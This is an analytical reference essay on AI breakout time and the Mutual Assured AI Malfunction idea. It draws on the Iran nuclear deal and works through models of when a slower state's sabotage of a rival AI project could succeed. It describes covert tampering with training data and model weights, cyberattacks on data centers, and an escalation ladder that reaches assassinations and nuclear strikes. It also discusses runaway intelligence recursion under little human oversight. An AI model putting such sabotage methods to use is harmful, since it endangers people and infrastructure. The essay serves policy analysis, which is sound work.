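# Sabotage threats as a substitute for equal AI breakout times

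## Breakout time and the problem of unequal margins

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state that abandons a limit on its program would need to build what the limit was meant to prevent. Some proposals would apply the measure to artificial intelligence, where governments may one day agree not to build systems they consider too dangerous. The states in such an agreement would probably be unequal. The state with the best models and the most chips could break out much faster than its rival, so the rival would depend on a promise it could not enforce by catching up. Some strategists think the slower state can accept this if it can credibly threaten to sabotage the faster state's AI projects. The best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), dates from March 2025.

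### The one-year standard in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, popularized the term "breakout time" in Washington, where it meant only the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The White House, in *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, put that time at two to three months before the deal and 12 months or more after it. In March 2015, Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, told a House committee that the one-year target would give "more than enough time to detect and act on any Iranian transgression," in testimony republished by the Center for Israel Education.

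Negotiators lengthened Iran's breakout time from three months to twelve by having it remove two-thirds of its centrifuges (the spinning machines that separate out uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs) and ship 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad. The stock of uranium matters because enriching it to 20 percent already takes about 90 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A country that has 20 percent uranium has only about a tenth of the work left to do on it.

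A long breakout time helps only if somebody notices the breakout. Detection time is the time between the start of a breakout and a rival's confident recognition of it. What remains after that is the breakout margin:

breakout margin = breakout time − detection time

Other states have to complete any response to a breakout within the margin. Richard Nephew, who had worked on Iran in the US government, thought the margin under the deal was nearly the full year because monitoring had become so good. In *The Iran Nuclear Agreement*, Nephew (2016) told the Senate that when Iran produced slightly more heavy water than the deal allowed, inspectors identified the excess within about a month. Nephew also valued the margin as time to work out whether a violation was cheating or an accident.

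Three other former officials made the same calculation and got a much smaller answer. Michael Hayden had run the CIA, Olli Heinonen had run nuclear safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Ray Takeyh had served in the State Department. In a Washington Post article published during the negotiations and reprinted by the Bahraini research center Derasat as *The Iran Time Bomb*, they argued that US intelligence agencies might need months to become confident enough to go to the president. Inspectors might then spend months arguing with Iran about access, and the UN Security Council would need a few more to agree on a response. Sanctions would begin to hurt only after that. The three also expected Iran to cheat in small steps, each too minor to provoke a crisis. Their objection applies well beyond Iran, since institutions spend much of detection time becoming confident in their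 own evidence.

The deal did not last long enough to settle the argument. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought by May 2025 that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce the uranium for a bomb. Yet US intelligence also judged that year that Iran was not building a weapon, so a short breakout time does not show that a state has decided to build one.

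The Iranian figure also left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025, US agencies estimated that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and afterwards they estimated a year, according to *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026). The one-year standard also covered only the facilities that Iran had declared, even though the US government thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb using secret ones.

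### From centrifuges to chips

For AI, breakout time is how long a state needs, after abandoning a limit, to build the AI system that the limit exists to prevent. A proposal for an AI pause, published in September 2026 shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, builds on the Iranian precedent. Its author argues against setting the limit just below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, because a cheater could develop a permitted system close to that level into a dangerous one before anyone noticed. The author would instead set the limit low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI. "Dangerous" here means AI that can conduct AI research entirely on its own, or that could enable a biological attack.

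The proposed breakout time is two to three years, rather than the one year used for Iran, to leave a margin for bad estimates. The aim is to be confident that the true figure is at least a year, which is a rough and admittedly arbitrary allowance for how slowly governments react. Negotiators could reach the target by permitting weaker models or fewer chips. A pause with a strong model and a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and twice as many chips.

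This would require a large sacrifice. The author thought fully autonomous AI research was one to two years away at the current pace, so the limit on permitted AI capabilities would have to be set below today's frontier. That would probably mean deleting the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The limit could not be set below the capabilities of models whose weights are already free to download, because nobody can recall them.

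All of these figures are less certain than the Iranian ones. The United States reportedly checked its assumptions about Iran by running centrifuges of the same model Iran used. A similar test of an AI breakout would come close to carrying one out.

The September 2026 proposal stresses two differences between uranium and AI that make AI breakout harder to contain. One is that AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Today's models already help researchers build their successors, whereas a pound of enriched uranium doesn't help enrich the next pound. The extreme case is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Anthropic calls nearly the same thing recursive self-improvement and stresses that AI has not reached it, as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

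In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan presents a model that shows how acceleration can affect breakout time. The model follows AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A halfway line can therefore be misleading, because a developer that stopped there and then resumed would need about three months to finish rather than nine. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

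Acceleration also weakens limits on hardware, because AI that can do AI research could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for missing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats this danger as a reason to stop before such AI exists.

The other difference is that large numbers of AI chips are already in data centers, with little monitoring, and each one can be used to make better AI. The Iran deal, by contrast, bound a country that had no bomb and whose known centrifuges inspectors could count. New chips are in some ways easier to control than centrifuges, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that the most advanced ones require, but controlling those machines doesn't restrict the chips that customers already own.

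If chip production continues during a pause, breakout time shrinks even while everyone obeys the rules. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and a follower that secretly resumes work on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. A follower that resumes after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, finds the same problem on a larger scale in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause software progress while their stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's paper says computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. On the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a burst of AI self-improvement would then run about 25 times faster than at the start of the pause, so one that would have taken a year would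 take about two weeks. The Iran nuclear deal avoided this problem by removing centrifuges.

### Why the slower state cannot simply race

An obvious way for a state to respond to a breakout is to break out itself. In Gan's analysis, this threat sustains an agreement because if the other side notices in time and restarts its own program, the cheater gets only the race it could have had without any agreement. But the threat is weaker when the state making it has a worse chance of winning that race.

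The follower's chances of winning a resumed race may be poor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Anthropic has argued that tighter US policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If both countries froze their programs now and the leader secretly resumed, a follower that noticed and restarted on the first day would still be about seven months behind, probably with fewer chips. Racing would not stop the leader from finishing first unless the leader had setbacks.

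A breakout by the follower has very different results. Gan considers a follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader for a time. The leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, so in this scenario the faster state can win even if it misses the entire violation.

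Gan does not work out the opposite case in the same detail, and mostly assumes that the slower state would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. The slower state may be in a worse position than its raw lag suggests. In the model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and a leader that broke out behind tight security would cut off much of that knowledge.

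Each state's margin depends on the other state's breakout time. The slower state has a small margin because its rival can break out quickly, while the faster state has a large one. This is a problem because the slower state has less time to respond and is also worse placed to do so.

How much unequal breakout times matter depends on what the leader gains by finishing first. The worst case for the slower state is that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, because the slower state would have no later chance to recover. If a breakout brought only a temporary commercial or military edge, the slower state might tolerate it, much as China tolerates a lag of several months now. Governments would have to act without knowing which of these outcomes they faced. Suspicion alone can do damage, because agreements that rest only on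 verification would become unstable if key states thought a sudden defection plausible, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

### Equalize the margins, or threaten sabotage

One remedy is to bring the breakout times closer together, for instance with equal compute caps, which limit the AI chips a party may hold or the computation it may use for training. It matters a great deal which side changes, because taking chips away from the leader lengthens the follower's margin, while letting the follower catch up shortens the leader's. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Leaders have reason to resist either approach. Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, worries that the plan would bring China nearly level with the United States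 and leave China much better placed to win if the deal collapsed.

The other remedy leaves breakout times unequal but lets the slower state threaten sabotage instead of racing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call this a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which AI development stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. The regime needs much less cooperation than a negotiated halt, but they rate its risk of war as high and that of a halt as low. They also think it is stable only while states can see into one another's projects and can damage them. The ratings are judgments by people who prefer the halt, but the two conditions follow from the idea itself, since a state cannot sabotage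 a project it cannot find or reach.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the act's failure. The United States had the option to punish Iran by reimposing sanctions or to deny it enriched uranium by bombing its enrichment plants. Mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, relies on punishment. Each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither has reason to strike first. A threat to sabotage an AI project works mainly by denial, because the attack is meant to stop the project from succeeding.

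Either kind of threat needs a red line, a stated or understood threshold that triggers a response when crossed. With Iran, the red line became one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, and the Arms Control Association complains that this encouraged people to think a military strike had to come before that point. AI has no equally natural quantity to use as a threshold. The start of intelligence recursion is an obvious candidate, but it would happen inside a rival's data centers. A state that advanced in small steps, as Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh expected Iran to do, also might never cross the line in a way that others could agree on.

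Denial also has to work within the breakout margin, because sabotage is too late once the dangerous system exists. Punishment can usually wait. Sanctions imposed months after a violation can still hurt, and a nuclear power can retaliate after the first missiles have landed. But a breakout that gave the faster state a decisive strategic advantage would let it prevent or ignore punishment, so the slower state would have to carry out either threat before the breakout was complete.

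## The proposal: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is a proposed standoff in which great powers would disable any AI project that threatened to dominate them, so that none would attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

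The proposal concerns projects to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost any intellectual task. Some Americans had proposed a new Manhattan Project, in which the United States would build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025) argued that rivals would sabotage such a project. They could easily find its data centers, and many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries. Keeping the project's secrets from a superpower would also take so much time and money that American AI would fall behind. The paper also rejects a moratorium, because either side could defect from it at any time.

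### Precursors

Writers on AI governance had already discussed the "rival AI deployment problem," in which a state has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can accept this, negotiate an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion, which might mean sanctions, clandestine operations or military strikes. Iran had faced all three kinds of threat over its nuclear program. Coercion is attractive because a state can use it without anyone else's consent. But sanctions and sabotage would probably only delay a determined rival, and each failure would create pressure for harsher measures, so an agreement looked like the least bad option.

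In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international agreement to ban large training runs worldwide. If a country outside the agreement started assembling the chips for one, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), points out that this assumes outsiders can recognize some level of AI progress and stop a project there. MAIM depends on the same assumption. But Yudkowsky's airstrikes would enforce a limit that many states had agreed on, while MAIM needs no agreement to start, and the states making the threats are also the targets.

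### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if one state built superintelligence before anyone else and kept it under control, it would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could develop new weapons faster than they could respond to them. Some of those weapons might undo nuclear deterrence by taking away a rival's ability to strike back. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja 2025), Hendrycks gave as examples a much better missile defense and AI that could locate submarines.

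If the state loses control of the AI it builds, it endangers its allies and its own citizens as well as its rivals. The risk is greatest during an intelligence recursion, when there would be little human oversight. Hendrycks imagined a lab with about 200 researchers suddenly gaining 100,000 excellent ones, all copies of an AI working at 100 times human speed.

Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project. This makes the argument stronger than a warning about runaway AI alone, because a government that dismisses that danger but believes superintelligence is possible still has to worry about a rival who stays in control of it.

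The leader could promise to use its AI peacefully, but others would have little reason to believe it, because nobody could enforce the promise once the leader had overwhelming power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that American assurances would comfort Russia. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers one possible solution in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025). The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney suspects that the United States would not want to accept such a strict limit.

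Rivals must also be able to stop the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they can for now. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs was lax when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, and they thought a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the leader would rather spend on AI.

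Hendrycks and colleagues therefore write that states seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion." States that assume this have little reason to try. The threat would cover only projects that might upset the balance of power, so ordinary AI development could continue, and states could go on competing over robots, chips and drones. The main example Hendrycks and colleagues give of a project that would be covered is an intelligence recursion, though critics doubt that outsiders could recognize one in time.

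This argument doesn't require the two sides to have equally good AI. The op-ed announcing the paper, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that Vladimir Putin will threaten sabotage even though Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because China can at least hope to compete.

Taking away a weaker state's ability to sabotage could be dangerous for the leading state. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

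### The ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where, and how far it has got. The next step is covert sabotage. An insider, perhaps under blackmail, could tamper with the training data or the model's weights. Hackers could also quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, which the developer might blame on its own engineers.

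If that isn't enough, the attacker can turn to open cyberattacks, for instance on the cooling systems of a data center or on a power plant that supplies it. The next step is physical attacks on data centers. The most severe step is broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks does not expect states to need physical attacks, and told Frazier that they could just disable the power plant. Delaney gives a harsher list of escalating steps, based partly on the paper's. In it, China might hire criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. The list also includes assassinations of leading AI researchers, conventional missile strikes and tactical nuclear strikes. The last step is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States, where the electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continent. Delaney considers the severe steps far less likely than the mild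 ones. A prediction that states will "maim" AI projects is therefore hard to judge without knowing which of these acts it includes.

Abecassis notes that escalating gradually gives the target chances to back down. It also suits an attacker who can learn how well the milder attacks work only by trying them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an early attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line, if talks have failed to make the line clear. But waiting to see the effect of each attack takes time, and the slower state has to finish escalating within its breakout margin.

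Abecassis points out that the threat shifts from denial to punishment at the top of the ladder, because it extends to assets outside the AI project. If sabotage could only slow the project, the slower state would have to rely more on punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

### Measures to keep it stable

Hendrycks and his coauthors do not expect this standoff to stay safe on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if governments make no preparations, the result will be "unstructured preemption," in which states attack on poor information and without a shared understanding of what an attack means. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes several measures to make the standoff safer.

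One proposal is to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a government can tell limited sabotage from the start of a war. Another is for states to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects, which would give leaders an option to use before missiles.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes building data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compared this to the Cold War idea of "city avoidance," under which the nuclear powers would aim at each other's military bases instead of their cities. Similarly, disabling a power plant that serves only a data center would hurt far fewer people than disabling one that also serves a city.

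Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could inspect a developer's code and report only whether it complied, revealing very little else. A state might refuse such inspections if a rival merely asked for them, but the authors think it would be more willing to accept them if the alternative was sabotage.

They also advise against fortification. States would protect their AI from terrorists and thieves but not from a superpower, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972. The reason, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

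The last measure is joint off-switches, which would give states a way to halt a project without attacking it.

A state can build up its cyber arsenal alone, but most of the other measures require states to keep their own projects exposed to attack. This is a bigger sacrifice for the faster state, whose projects others most want to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. So even if a sabotage threat can make up for unequal breakout times, a stable version would still take a good deal of negotiation.

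MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for "some years," until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify better. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an eventual exit through an intelligence recursion, but a slow one that many states supervise. MAIM would thus give states time to decide how superintelligence arrives and who has a say in it. Since the aim is not to prevent superintelligence forever, the sabotage threat needs to work only until something better is ready.

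### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Hendrycks told Frazier that the acronym was chosen mostly for the allusion and that the two differed in many ways. But the authors had encouraged a closer comparison. The op-ed in TIME said that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation," and the paper's conclusion mentioned a "retaliatory response."

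Peter Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM did not meet the conditions that make MAD work, because retaliation would be less reliable and the victim of an attack might not know who was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this was the wrong test. Under MAD, a state responds after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the rival finishes its project. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before Iran has a bomb. They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur is.

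The reply on attribution is convincing if the attack only has to make the project fail, but weaker if the attack is also meant as a warning. If a training run fails and the developer blames a software bug, the project loses time but no one has been warned. An attacker that wants to show how seriously it takes a recursion has to give up some secrecy, and with it some protection from reprisals.

Acting early is also harder to get right than retaliating after a nuclear strike, when a state already knows the strike has happened. A state that sabotages an AI project has to predict what the project will become, and if the prediction is wrong, it will have attacked a rival unnecessarily.

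MAD requires weapons that can survive a first strike, while MAIM requires AI projects that remain vulnerable and rivals who can still reach them at the decisive moment. A submarine can keep its deterrent value for decades, but a cyberattack may become useless once the target fixes a single software flaw.

### Does MAIM already exist?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage bids for superintelligence anyway, and that expecting sabotage will restrain them. They also argue that governments should strengthen this standoff because it is safer than the alternatives. This recommendation is easy to confuse with the prediction.

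The descriptive claim is best read as a forecast, though the paper's wording varies. A heading calls MAIM "the default," the summary says the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, and an FAQ answer says it "may soon exist." Hendrycks told Frazier in March 2025 that the paper described "where the world might be at later," and that Chinese officials were probably not yet thinking this way.

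Barnett and Scher say only that a regime of sabotage threats may be a default. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody could yet see states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. A reasonable answer would be that governments did not yet take superintelligence seriously enough, but this makes the forecast depend on governments doing so before it is too late to act. A commenter on Hendrycks's post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, complained that the paper presented what its authors wanted as inevitable.

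Delaney tries to put a number on the forecast. The estimate treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives a probability to each of three premises:

1. China expects that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence: about 70 percent.
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months: about 60 percent.
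3. If both of those hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60 percent.

Multiplying them gives

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

or about one chance in four. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly for much longer. Whether the standoff would then last for years is a separate question, which Delaney thinks depends on whether states can verify that nobody is breaking out in secret.

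The premises are debatable. Delaney expects China to pay closer attention as AI improves, but notes that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, in which case China would have less to fear. China might also hold back because it feared escalation or hoped to catch up by copying American models. Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, though hawks might see backing down as weakness.

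The 25 percent figure does not quite measure what Delaney says it does, and it is probably too low as an estimate of the chance of a six-month delay, if one accepts Delaney's other judgments. Premise 2 already includes the six-month delay, so on these numbers the chance that China feels threatened and then causes such a delay is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 percent. The final 60 percent adds the condition that the United States gives in. The calculation also leaves out the case in which deterrence works perfectly. If the United States never tried to build superintelligence because it expected sabotage, China would have no need to attack, and premise 2 would be false.

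A six-month delay may also be too short for the slower state to catch up. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, China would not quite catch up during the delay, even if its own work continued at full speed.

The answer depends heavily on the kind of attack. One commenter on Delaney's essay thought China was about 95 percent likely to try low-level sabotage and put the combined probability near 60 percent, but gave only a 20 percent chance that China would go as far as direct strikes. Another commenter thought 70 percent was much too high for the first premise, because senior Chinese officials would find the danger too outlandish. These are personal judgments, but they suggest that routine hacking of AI projects is much more likely than a threat strong enough to stop one.

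The normative claim needs a separate argument, because a standoff can be likely without being desirable. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Which risk to run depends on how bad nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

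Two people could therefore accept the same forecast and give a government opposite advice. Someone who wanted MAIM to succeed would advise keeping American data centers remote and not trying to secure them against China. Someone who preferred an American victory would advise fortifying them, spreading training across many sites and promising severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney thinks both should support research on verification, since either might later want an agreement that the two countries could check.

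## How much time sabotage needs, and how much it must win

A sabotage threat can make up for a longer breakout time only if the slower state could attack before its rival finished and the attacks would delay the rival long enough to matter.

### The timing and setback conditions

Call the faster state's breakout time *a* and the detection time *d*, both in months. Once the slower state has detected a breakout, its leaders have to decide what to do, and its hackers or armed forces then have to do it. All of this must happen before the breakout is complete:

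*d* + decision time + attack time < *a*

The timing condition is that the decision and the attack must both fit within the breakout margin. Well in advance, a state can prepare an attack, for instance by breaking into the rival's networks and staying there, and its leaders can settle what they would do. Detection time is harder to cut because most of the evidence is inside the rival's data centers.

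An attack that comes in time may still achieve too little, because the rival can repair the damage and carry on. Suppose the slower state needs *b* months to build the same system, and starts its own breakout the moment it detects the rival's. It will finish in month *d* + *b*. If nobody interferes, the rival finishes in month *a* and then has the system to itself for *d* + *b* − *a* months. Sabotage has to shorten that period to the tolerable lead, *L*, which is the longest period of a rival's sole possession that the slower state would accept without attacking. The total setback from all successful attacks, *S*, must therefore satisfy the setback condition:

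*S* ≥ *d* + *b* − *a* − *L*

Slow detection makes both conditions harder for the slower state to meet. Each extra month of delay leaves one month less for the attack and adds one month to the setback the attack must cause.

The setback that sabotage must cause depends on the gap between the two breakout times, but the time available for it depends only on the faster state's breakout time. Negotiators could therefore give the slower state more time to attack by setting the limit further back from dangerous AI. If that added six months to both breakout times, the slower state would have six more months to attack but would need to cause the same setback as before.

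The setback condition also assumes that the slower state can build the system at all. If it can't, as may be true of Russia, no single setback to its rival would be large enough, because the slower state would never finish. It would have to keep sabotaging the rival until the rival gave up or another country caught up.

### A worked example

The following example was made up for this reference, and its numbers are not estimates. The faster state can break out in 6 months and the slower state in 18. The slower state detects the breakout after 2 months and takes another 2 to decide and attack. It would tolerate a 6-month lead.

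The attack lands in month 4, two months before the breakout would be complete, so the slower state meets the timing condition. It finishes its own system in month 20. Without sabotage, the rival would finish in month 6 and have the system to itself for 14 months, which is 8 more than the slower state would tolerate:

*S* ≥ 2 + 18 − 6 − 6 = 8 months

Now suppose that each successful attack costs the rival 4 months, and that each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success. The slower state needs two successes. If it makes two attempts, the chance that both work is

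0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

So a saboteur who would probably succeed with any one attack still has about a one-in-three chance of falling short.

If the faster state needed only 3 months, an attack in month 4 would come a month after the dangerous system was built, and skill at sabotage would make no difference. The slower state could avoid this by preparing well enough to attack two weeks after detection, in the middle of month 3. But its rival's shorter breakout time would also widen the gap between them, so the slower state would now have to set its rival back 11 months. That would take three successes, with a joint chance of 51 percent.

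The table changes one number at a time. In every row, the slower state makes only as many attempts as it needs successes.

| Change from the example | Attack lands | Setback needed | Successes needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | 8 months | 2 | 64% |
| Detection takes 3 months | Month 5 | 9 months | 3 | 51% |
| Slower state can break out in 13 months | Month 4 | 3 months | 1 | 80% |
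| No lead is tolerable | Month 4 | 14 months | 4 | 41% |
| A 12-month lead is tolerable | Month 4 | 2 months | 1 | 80% |
| Each success costs only 2 months | Month 4 | 8 months | 4 | 41% |
| Faster state can break out in 3 months | Month 4 (too late) | 11 months | 3 | 0% |

The third row uses Finke's figure of seven months for the American lead over China. A gap that small makes the slower state's task much easier.

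The tolerable lead is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends on how quickly the leader could turn its AI into power over other countries. If the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage on the first day, the slower state could tolerate no lead at all. But there are reasons to expect this to take longer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite skeptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. This applies more to missile defenses than to cyberweapons, which an AI could write and use without a factory.

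### Repeated attacks and uneven setbacks

The 64 percent figure is for a state that can make exactly two attempts. A state that could keep trying would do better, but only if its first success came before the rival finished. Suppose it can attack every two months, starting in month 4. If the first attack fails, the rival finishes in month 6, just as the second would land. If the first succeeds, the rival's finishing date moves to month 10, which leaves time for attacks in months 6 and 8. The chance that at least one of those succeeds is 96 percent, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.96, or about 77 percent. With monthly attacks, the overall chance rises to about 96 percent, mainly because the slower state gets two chances at a first success before month 6.

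Launching several attacks at once would also make at least one success more likely. But the delays they cause might overlap. If two attacks each shut down the same data center for four months, starting on the same day, they delay the rival by four months in total.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 also treats the attempts as independent, and real attacks would probably not be. The first might alert the rival, which would then fix the flaws the second was going to use. If that halved the second attack's chance of success to 40 percent, the joint chance would fall to 32 percent. But if both attacks depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain kind of control system was vulnerable, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the joint chance could be as high as 80 percent.

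The assumption that every success costs four months is the weakest one in the example. The size of a setback depends partly on when the attack lands, because an attack that slows a project only affects the work that remains. If the attack lands in month *t* and leaves the project running at a fraction *s* of its former speed, then

setback = (*a* − *t*) × (1/*s* − 1)

Late detection weakens an attack that slows the rival's project, because less work remains to be slowed. In the example, two months of work remain in month 4. Destroying half the rival's chips, if that halved its speed, would stretch those two months to four, a delay of two months. To cause an eight-month delay, the attack would have to cut the project to a fifth of its speed and hold it there for ten months. Destroying half the chips in month 1 would cause a five-month delay, because five months of work would remain.

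The setback also depends on which part of the project stops. Nobody has measured this for sabotage, but forecasters have modeled similar delays that AI companies might impose on themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, such a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even so, it would take about a hundred such interruptions to add up to the eight months in the example.

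Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait for each model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A saboteur who destroyed the newest model might likewise gain little time if the older one survived.

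These results suggest that a saboteur should focus on disrupting research more than any one training run. On Lifland's figures, keeping each new model out of research for 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. That is several times the delay from stopping one pretraining run for six weeks. An attack that shut down the chips would also stop the experiments and the AIs doing research, so the setback might be close to the full length of the outage. A delay of four months per successful attack is plausible for that kind of shutdown but much too high for a spoiled training run. How long hackers or missiles could keep a project shut down is a separate question.

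The rival can also retaliate. Each month by which it delays the slower state's breakout adds a month to the setback that the slower state must inflict, so equal delays leave the leader's advantage unchanged. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, where people play the governments in an imagined AI race, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. The games are a small sample, though, and players' guesses about sabotage partly determine the outcomes.

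### How long a recursion would take

Most of the argument over timing is about intelligence recursion. If a state broke out by starting a recursion, its breakout time would be roughly how long the recursion took to produce a system that could dominate others.

Hendrycks has written that a recursion "would likely take months" and that outsiders could notice and sabotage it. Abecassis replies that others find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast to identify and respond to. Abecassis also thinks that waiting until a rival deploys AI capable of recursion means reacting at the last possible moment. The step from a permitted use, such as writing software autonomously, to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short.

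Hendrycks and Khoja describe this objection as a claim that a recursion could take "days to weeks," although Abecassis's essay gives no figure. They answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt."

If a recursion took only weeks, sabotage would be hopeless for any government that needed two months to notice it. A recursion of "months to years" doesn't guarantee enough time either, because one that took three months would be over before the attack began in the worked example. Three months is also about how long a developer in Gan's model would need to finish if it had stopped at the halfway line. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on the recursion lasting longer than detection, decision and attack combined, but they don't estimate how long those would take. The leader might also gain a dangerous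 advantage before it reached superintelligence, which would shorten the breakout further.

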